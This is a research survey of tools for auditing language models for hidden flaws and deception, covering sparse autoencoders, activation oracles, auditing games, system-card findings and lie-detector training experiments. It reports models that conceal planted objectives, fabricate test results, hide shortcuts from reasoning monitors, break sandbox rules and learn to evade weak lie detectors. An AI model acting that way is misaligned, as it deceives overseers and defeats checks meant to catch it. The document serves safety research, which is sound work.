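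A probe trained on honest mistakes might not work on deliberate ones. It may have learned to recognize when a model is struggling, and a model that knows the right answer but defends another may not be struggling. Researchers could test this by having the same model defend the right and the wrong answer to each question, which would keep difficulty constant, and by comparing the probe with a good reader of the text. The same method could test whether the probe finds where the error is, but only if the model had chosen where to put it.

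## Audits: looking for hidden flaws in whole models

A probe detects one property, which the researcher has to choose before training it. An auditor who receives a new model does not know which flaws to look for. The model might flatter its users, favour one government or invent test results, or it might have a flaw nobody has thought of, for which there are no labelled examples to train a probe on. Auditors therefore use general-purpose tools to describe the model's hidden states, and investigate whatever looks suspicious.

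Auditors usually want to learn about the model as a whole rather than a single answer. A probe might flag one clause of the tax bill as a likely trick, while an audit might reveal that the drafter works for the company that benefits. For flaws that nobody can check, the most useful finding would be that a model regularly argues for conclusions it represents as false.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of ingredients, called features. It learns the features from a large collection of hidden states, without labels. For a hidden state h, it computes how active each feature is and then rebuilds the state from the active ones:

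fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, uᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constant that detect it, dᵢ is its direction (a list of numbers as long as h), and c is a constant. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes heavy use of features. There are usually many more features than numbers in h, but only a few are active at once.

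The auditor sees the most active features at each token, with short labels. In a reply about new legislation, for example, "AI regulation" might have an activity of 3.0 and "criticism of government" 1.2. People or other models write these labels after looking at texts that activate the feature, so a label can overstate what the feature's activity shows. A feature labelled "concealment" might be active because the model is hiding something, or because it is reading a rule against hiding things.

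The features can also leave out what the auditor needs. The loss measures how well they rebuild the hidden state as a whole, so a verdict that makes up only a small part of that state may get no feature of its own. The lists of active features are also long and noisy. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) took the 50 most active features at every token of 50 general prompts, then needed another model to discard the tokens whose features had no common theme.

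### Steering

Steering, which several of the probing experiments also used, adds a direction v to the model's hidden states as it writes:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength. For an audit, v might be the average difference between the hidden states of honest and dishonest replies to the same questions. The auditor compares the resulting reply with the ordinary one, hoping that a model pushed towards honesty will reveal information it otherwise withholds.

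A steered model may also confess to faults it does not have. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this happened often and sent the investigation in the wrong direction. Such a confession is only a lead until the auditor sees the fault in the model's behavior.

Steering can also test whether a representation affects what a model does. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic looks for unspoken signs that a model represents its situation as a test, suppresses them, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

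### Decoders that answer in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer written questions about another model's hidden states. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add a hidden state v from the model under study to the oracle's own hidden state h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so this formula rescales v to the same length as h. The auditor can then ask something like "What is the assistant's goal?" and get a sentence in reply.

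The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it had to answer questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as what tone to take. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose hidden states it had received.

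This makes an activation oracle a reporter in the sense used in eliciting latent knowledge, with the same weakness. It was trained on statements people could check, so asking it whether an uncheckable argument is sound again relies on easy-to-hard generalization. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one possible failure, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the hidden states and answers from that text alone. Anyone with the text could give the same answer, and if an argument's flaw does not show in the text, the oracle would report that the argument looks fine.

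*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle further for a particular use can give it a blind spot for a concept instead of making it a better specialist. An auditor looking for that concept would then get a falsely reassuring answer.

A newer kind of decoder describes a hidden state without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. A sparse autoencoder has the same aim, but uses a list of features instead of text.

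This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, the researchers could use them to infer a user's occupation. But the two copies could also use a phrase as a private code, which is the objection the judges raised to similar entries for the 2022 ELK prize.

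### Recovering secrets that researchers planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models had a secret word, which it would help the user guess without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used internals. In another test, the prompt contained coded instructions that the model followed but would not reveal. The oracle recovered these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of that kind. A third set of models had learned to assume that the user was a man, or a woman, and to deny making that assumption.

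The best method that did not use internals simply had the model continue a user message that began "The secret is…". The oracle did at least as well as this method on two of the three tasks. Its main advantage was convenience, since it needed only one question, while the earlier tools needed procedures of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each secret.

In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between a model's hidden states before and after extra training. It could detect from harmless prompts that one model had been trained to give risky financial advice. Earlier interpretability tools did about as well. This method requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, so it doesn't help if the fault developed gradually from the start of training.

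An auditor who did not know the secret word would have got a wrong answer from the oracle about four times in five, and could not have told from the answer alone that it was wrong.

### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, which tests people as well as tools, one group plants a hidden aim in a model and other groups try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first used invented documents to teach a model about biases in the automated judges used in training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases, and finally to conceal that it was doing so.

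The planted aim is close to what debate is supposed to prevent, because the model tried to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of giving good answers. But once an auditor suspected this aim, they could easily check for it by asking for a recipe and seeing whether it contained chocolate.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They had the model's weights, and therefore its hidden states, along with its training data. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies.

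The game does not show how much access to the internals helped, because every team that had it also had the training data, which included the invented documents about biased judges. A team with only the data might have succeeded just as easily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence that the internals help. In an automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents with the researchers' decoder did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

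Messages alone were also not enough in a 2025 game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite both games as reasons to build something repeatable. A human team can play only once because its members learn the answer at the end.

### Auditing 56 models with an agent

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, either with sample conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training had them imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter training also penalized confessions. The combinations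 make 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each tool's success rate comes from 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour |
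|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second model that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second model that prompted it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a second model that chose the first words of its replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from an existing automated test | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the models' internals. The five that do helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference when the behaviour came from sample conversations. After the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

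No tool did well on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Training a model to hide a behaviour from a questioner therefore made the behaviour harder to find with every method, even though the training penalized only what the models said, not what their hidden states contained.

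Access to a model's internals sometimes helped the agent a lot. One model criticized AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two text-only tools.

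A correct reading did not always lead the agent to the flaw. Another model wrote programs with a hidden flaw. They passed their tests by including the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was copying in the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. An agent may also ignore a useful tool, or be distracted by a noisy one.

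A stronger investigator might close part of this gap. But the scoring was generous, because a developer given ten guesses about a real model would still have to find out which one was right. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that emerge over the whole of training, because the brief extra training used to plant them tends to change a small, easily read part of the model.

### What developers report about their own models

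Developers also audit models that nobody has deliberately corrupted. They publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. On 1 September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. For the section on internals, it gave a Claude-based investigator the natural language decoder and transcripts of the model's work. The investigator looked for places where the hidden states differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

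In the clearest case, the model reported test results that it apparently represented internally as made up. A user asked for a better computer opponent in a browser game. The model wrote two versions and reported that in its runs the second one "wins decisively". It had no tool for running code, so it hadn't run either version. The decoder's descriptions at the words "wins decisively" included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

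The missing tool independently confirms that the report was false, but the only evidence that the model knew this as it wrote comes from the decoder. The decoder may have been right, but a careful reader of the conversation could also have worked out that no test had taken place, so the descriptions might reflect the surrounding text more than what the model itself had concluded. A good comparison would give another model the same text without the hidden states and see whether its descriptions were just as critical.

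In a second case, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the decoder described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". It was a test, and much later the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play. These facts give the decoder's description some independent support, but they do not show that the model had believed this all along, or that the belief affected its behaviour.

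Anthropic lists other patterns without examples. In one, the model represents a caveat as important but leaves it out of its answer. In another, it breaks a rule and represents this as wrong, but describes it as routine. In a third, it reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action when it seems to have already decided to take it. Mirtaheri and Belkin similarly found that hidden states can reveal a conclusion before the reasoning begins.

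The omitted caveat comes closest to a known flaw in an argument, but the model could presumably have put it into words, as with the deliberate errors that Panfilov and colleagues studied.

Anthropic says that these patterns match those in earlier models and that none of them indicates "significant misalignment concerns". The evidence also has limits for anyone who wants to use the decoder as a detector. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them as suspicious. Without the same analysis of ordinary transcripts, nobody can say how often the decoder would describe an honest report as fabricated.

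Claude also did much of the interpreting. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, objects that Anthropic's evaluators are mostly from the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to the decoder, because both its halves start as copies of the model they describe.

### Earlier cards and unspoken suspicion of tests

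The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview relied more on sparse autoencoders. According to a third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic learned the features from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and estimated which ones affected its output. The features' labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

The model had sometimes acted recklessly. In one case, it gained the ability to run any command by using a file-editing tool to write to a command line's input. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the same summary, states that features for concealment and manipulation were active during such episodes, even when the model's written reasoning didn't make clear what it understood. The page concludes that the model was aware that it was deceiving people.

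That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The record of commands confirms what the model did, but the only sign that it meant to hide its actions comes from its internals. A decoder's output agreed with the features, but both tools read the same hidden states, so both could be responding to text about security and evasion.

Test awareness is a more common finding. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of them, the natural language decoder indicated that the model suspected a test more than 5% of the time, but in most of the evaluations the model's own text almost never mentioned this suspicion. In one evaluation, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down, and it refused to blackmail him. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the decoder's description was "this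 feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, including variations of the prompt. Changing a prompt and watching the model's behaviour is an outside check, whereas a second interpretability tool shares some of the first one's weaknesses. These checks support the individual cases better than they support the 5% figure, which depends on how well the decoder measures suspicion.

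Models now also say in their text that they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models did this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It treats interpretability as one of several sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, transcript reviews and outside tests.

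### From checkable faults to uncheckable ones

| Finding | Evidence from outside the internals | What only the internals suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets and behaviours in test models | Researchers planted them | Nothing |
| Mythos 5.1 reported test runs that never took place | The model had no tool for running code | It represented the report as invented |
| Mythos 5.1 treated a simulated conversation as graded | It was a test, and the model later considered a role-play | It held this view long before writing it down |
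| Mythos Preview broke rules | The record of its commands | It intended to conceal this |
| Opus 4.6 suspected tests without saying so | Changes to prompts, in some cases | How often this happened |

In each case, outside evidence establishes what happened, but the system cards' claims about what the model knew go beyond that evidence. This is tolerable when a model reports a test it never ran, because a developer can penalize the false report without settling what the model knew. But nobody can show that an obfuscated argument is false, so the developer would have to rely entirely on the claim about what the model knew.

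Auditors also depend on questioning the model. In the AI-regulation case, the features suggested a topic, and the agent then questioned the model until its bias became obvious. But questioning the author of an obfuscated argument would not expose the false step, because the author does not know where it is.

An audit might still expose the habit of writing such arguments. Researchers could train a model to defend false conclusions with large trees of claims, using problems whose answers they had withheld, and then give it to auditors who did not know about the training. *AuditBench* describes no behaviour of this kind. If the auditors found the habit, they could confirm it on the solved problems. That would justify distrusting the model's arguments on unsolved problems too, but the distrust would apply equally to its sound arguments.

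## Training experiments: putting a detector's reading into the reward

A judge who can't see the flaw in an obfuscated argument will reward it, and training will then produce more arguments like it. If a probe could show that the model represents the argument's conclusion as false, the developer could lower the score before training reinforced such arguments. An audit of the trained model comes too late to prevent this.

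### Three uses of a reading

A developer can use a probe's reading to change the model's reward, to alert the judge, or to test the finished model independently, in which case the reading must stay out of training. Someone who could tell that the drafter of the tax bill expected it to raise no money would have similar choices. They could cut her fee or warn the legislators, who would then read the bill more suspiciously. They could also tell no one, and check later whether paying drafters for every bill that passes had made them less honest.

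Alerting the judge to a detector's reading has much the same effect as putting the reading into the reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that giving human labellers a "deception alarm" amounts to training with the detector. The alarm changes the labellers' verdicts, which set the reward, so a detector remains independent of training only if the judge never sees its readings.

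### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, studied preference learning, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, and two answers that other models wrote in advance, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, one answer admits it and the other denies it.

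The detector enters the process at a single point:

1. The researchers train a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the true labels. It reads the middle layer at the end of each answer.
2. The probe scores the answers in the remaining examples. Those it flags go to an expensive labeller who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers a lie.
3. The labellers' choices train a reward model, which learns to score answers.
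4. The language model trains to get high scores from the reward model.

Both labellers were simulations that followed a fixed rule. A truthful answer was worth 1, a flagged lie −1 and an unflagged lie 2. The chance that the lie won a comparison was

e^(score of lie) / (e^(score of lie) + e^(score of truth))

which is about 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. An unflagged lie still earns the most, so the method doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

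With these scores, if the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. That is less than the 1 for a truthful answer whenever t is above one-third. In the experiments, a detector that caught half of all lies was far from enough, although this calculation suggests it would be. Training against a detector can also teach a model to satisfy the detector without becoming honest.

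Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes new answers and learns from their scores. In DPO (direct preference optimization), it learns only from the stored pairs, without a reward model. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
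|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to how much each method lets the model explore.

The detector was still of some use even on the model that lied 93% of the time. Many of that model's answers scored well above honest ones, though below the cut-off used in training. A lower cut-off would have caught many of them but also produced more false alarms.

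### The penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, here a copy saved just before this stage of training. GRPO maximizes

reward − β × D

where D, the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the model writes. Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. D is zero if the two models behave identically. For scale, a D of 0.15 is the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 77% of the time.

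Developers mostly use this penalty to keep the text fluent, but here it also affected honesty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero, while a β below 0.05 left about 90% of answers deceptive. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

The penalty helps only if the reference model is honest. The Llama models had been trained to be honest before the experiment. If a model wrote obfuscated arguments before the detector was introduced, the penalty would tend to preserve them. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong penalty, since recent training of reasoning models uses weaker and weaker penalties.

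### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

The effect of model size was hard to predict because larger models give clearer signals to a probe but also make better reward models, which can learn more precisely which lies the cheap labeller prefers. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and six Qwen 3 models (0.6 billion to 32 billion). They used a method similar to GRPO and adjusted the penalty automatically to keep D near 0.15, because the same β lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts.

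With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Qwen showed a similar but noisier trend, which disappeared when the detector caught 70% or less.

The 14% rate may seem high for a detector that misses only one lie in a hundred, partly because the final test used a fixed and very strict cut-off. It flagged an answer only if the probe gave at least a 99.9% probability that it was a lie, so some of the lies counted as undetected would have been flagged during training.

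The detector explains only part of the improvement with size. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that two things predicted how often a trained model would lie undetected: how strongly its reward model preferred undetected lies, and how often the reference model already told them. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, they could not show that either mattered more. Larger reference models lied less to begin with, which helps explain why the larger final models also lied less. The researchers also ran few experiments at 405 billion parameters.

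A cheaper version drops the labeller and gives every flagged answer a score of −1, whether or not the answer is true. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, roughly 10% to 20% of answers were undetected lies under both versions. Once the detector exists, the cheaper version doesn't need anyone who can recognize the truth, so it is closer to what a developer would need for arguments that nobody can check.

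### When the detector learned from different lies

A developer with no labelled examples of obfuscated arguments would have to train the probe on something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this by training probes on two other collections of true and false statements and using them on DolusChat. These probes kept undetected lies about as low as probes trained on DolusChat did, but they flagged many more honest answers. When set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen, while the other probes flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

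Which model wrote the answers also mattered. In another test, the researchers had the model under study write its own truthful and deceptive answers. A probe trained on the original answers, which other models had written, flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers as deceptive at the highest settings. Training the probe on the model's own answers mostly solved this for the 70-billion-parameter model, but that requires knowing which of those answers are lies.

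False alarms would be especially harmful in debate. The honest arguments that prover-estimator debate fails to reward are long and depend on every step, and a detector trained on short answers might flag them because they are unfamiliar. If the reward penalizes whatever the detector flags, each false alarm would train the model to avoid a sound argument.

DolusChat also contains no lies that only the model could recognize. Every lie contradicts facts in the prompt, so a reader of the conversation can identify it. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a monitor that reads the text would do better than the probe here, and they want to test cases where the relevant facts are hidden from such a monitor. Their experiments show how training responds to a detector of known accuracy, but for obfuscated arguments, nobody knows whether a detector catches 95% of the lies or 57%. In the GRPO experiments,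 the model ended up mostly honest at the higher rate and mostly dishonest at the lower one.

### Using the probe as the reward

The FAR.AI experiments used the probe only to decide who labelled an answer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) made a probe's score part of the reward. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to reduce unsupported claims in long answers from Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled claims using web searches, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and another probe scored the retraction or correction. The reward multiplied that score by ratings for clarity and relevance. During training, the scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model.

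Unsupported claims fell by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer of them unaided. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the repaired claims themselves. These last two gains, 48 points in total, require running the probes while the model is in use. The model's unaided answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

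Computing the reward for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web searches would have cost about $344,000. The probes also beat Gemma by nearly 15 percentage points at choosing the best of 256 attempted repairs. Prasad and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma represents more than it can put into words. However, the probes had learned from Gemini's labels, while Gemma scored the repairs without that help.

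The researchers also used Gemini's labels to judge whether the final answers had improved, although they audited many of them by hand. They caution that longer training might give a different result. These claims can be checked with a web search, which is how the probes' labels were produced.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Google described a less successful case in October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A small training run, not part of any released model, had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

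Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the use of related words, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures count the same shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the model's wording stayed about the same, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

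This result is a reason to be careful about penalizing whatever a supervisor reads, but it concerns text, not hidden states. A probe on the hidden states might still have detected the silent shortcuts.

Such accidents do not always have a measurable effect. OpenAI found that automated graders had seen the written reasoning in some of its training runs, and argued that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, and adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos.

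### The dispute over training on internals

Zvi Mowshowitz argues against any such training in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He writes that developers should train only on a model's output and never on the methods they use to find out what it is doing, because they would lose those methods when they most need them. Google follows a similar rule for written reasoning. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use what the monitors find to fix faulty training tasks, which removes opportunities for shortcuts without penalizing the model's reasoning.

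Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on this technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, though he does not claim that developers should already use it on their largest models. He argues that some goals are easier to specify with internals than with behaviour, for example that a model's good behaviour should not depend on knowing it is being watched. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid this only for hidden states when it is allowed for behaviour.

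Nanda also expects the danger to depend on the task. Training tends to find the easiest way to reduce the loss, so a probe may work if it only has to nudge the model towards honest behaviour that it could learn anyway. It is more likely to fail when dishonesty is the only way to score well. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe during a run, because they might produce a model that no probe can read.

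One commenter objected that developers need some evidence they have never trained on. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check the internals, but once they train on the internals they have nothing left to check. The same commenter feared that companies would adopt any useful technique until somebody proved it harmful. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, so others, such as activation oracles, might still work on a model after linear probes had failed. He added that he does not yet trust any lie detector, so the independent test that critics want to protect may not exist.

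The essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models, but defends the wider research programme by analogy with the brain. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's own reward seems to respond to internal beliefs.

When a model knows about a flaw that no one can check, the case for using its internals is stronger than usual, because neither the judge nor a text monitor has another way to withhold the reward. The need for an independent test is also stronger. Every prompt in Cundy and Gleave's experiment contained the facts, so they could tell that one of their models was lying 93% of the time. When nobody can check the arguments, the only warning might come from a second detector kept out of training, as they recommend, and developers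 would first need evidence that this detector works.

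## Validation: testing a flaw detector where people cannot check the answer

Developers can measure a flaw detector's accuracy only on arguments that people have checked. To rely on it for arguments that nobody can check, they have to assume that it is equally accurate on those.

### What the alarms reveal by themselves

Suppose a detector reads 10,000 arguments, of which 1% are flawed. It catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. That makes 80 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 45% of the alarms are correct. It misses the other 20 flawed arguments. If only 0.1% of the arguments were flawed, 8 of about 108 alarms, or about 7%, would be correct.

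A judge who sees only the 179 alarms cannot work out any of this. A detector that wrongly flags 1.79% of sound arguments would raise 179 alarms even if none of the arguments were flawed. Someone who knew the detector's error rates could estimate the number of flaws from the number of alarms, but those rates come from other arguments and may not hold for these. With the same 179 alarms, the estimate would be about 37 flawed arguments if the false-alarm rate here were 1.5%, and about 162 if it were 0.5%.

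Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error of this kind in a lie detector whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set its cut-off, the detector caught 73.2%. Among the 10,000 arguments, that is the difference between missing 4 flaws and missing 27. The share of correct alarms would fall only from 49% to about 43%, so someone who checked only the alarms might not notice. Cooney and colleagues could measure the drop because they had labelled examples.

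### Why deception is hard to label

Testing a detector requires examples it should flag and examples it should pass. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They consider this lack the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. To label an example, you have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

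A misleading act may be only a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Language models are hard to place on this scale. In one earlier experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring certain nationalities when it summarized loan applications, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor or picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries would look the same either way.

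A model may also be role-playing. MASK, an honesty test that other researchers have used to evaluate lie detectors, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention and then promised him they were. MASK's rules count this as dishonest, but Gemini seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

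Sometimes the prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it said it was Gemini again as soon as they asked it to stop role-playing. A researcher who labelled Gemini's claim in the first conversation a lie might have mislabelled a sincere mistake.

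Labels can be wrong even when the prompt contains all the relevant facts. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know about any rodents in the building. The model admitted that they did, but made up the claim that the problem was confined to areas well away from the sanctuary. MASK scored the reply as honest because it checks only whether the model lied about what the staff knew. A second model that read the whole exchange classified the reply as deceptive. Smith and colleagues often found such verdicts more convincing than MASK's.

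### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think each helps but none is enough alone. One is to label responses as deceptive or honest based on the model's written reasoning, since a written plan to deceive leaves little doubt that the model is deceiving. But this method labels a deceptive response as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A detector that does well on these labels might also have learned only to recognize text about deceiving.

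Researchers can also train a known belief into a model, for example with invented documents like those in the 2025 auditing game. They then have to check that the model really holds the belief, which brings back the original problem. Training the model to hide the belief makes checking even harder. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that change what a model does as well as what it says.

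Another option is to study models at work, where their actions can contradict their words. But a single action usually has many possible explanations, and the models of 2025 may not have deceived anyone strategically in natural settings. Developers could also hope that a detector trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody can test this and that a developer needs evidence before pausing a release because of an alarm.

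The remaining workaround is to ignore motives and look for statements that the model knows to be false. This is close to what a detector of known but unverifiable flaws does, and it avoids some of the difficulties. A judge deciding whether to reward an argument needs to know if its conclusion is false, regardless of whether the author wrote it from habit or by design. Role-play also complicates the labels less, because a debate's conclusion is true or false no matter who was assigned to defend it.

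Ground truth can show that the conclusion is false, but the experimenter also needs to know that the model arguing for it represents it as false. To find out, researchers usually ask the model the same question in a neutral setting and assume that its view stays the same while it argues. Gemini's behaviour as Qwen suggests that this assumption can fail, and an instruction to defend an answer might similarly change a debater's view of it.

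Missed flaws are hard to score when experimenters cannot tell whether the author knew that the argument's conclusion was false. If the author did not know, a detector that reads beliefs is right to raise no alarm, and counting this as a miss makes the detector look worse than it is. But if experimenters excuse every missed argument by assuming that the author didn't know, no miss can count against a detector.

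### Checking a belief is also lie detection

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that proving a model holds a hidden belief is a form of lie detection. Experimenters can therefore build tests only from lies that are visible somewhere. The researchers trained 13 models to discuss a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One model assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine endings in a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its reasoning and translations both show the belief, but a detector that reads only the denial has no evidence of it.

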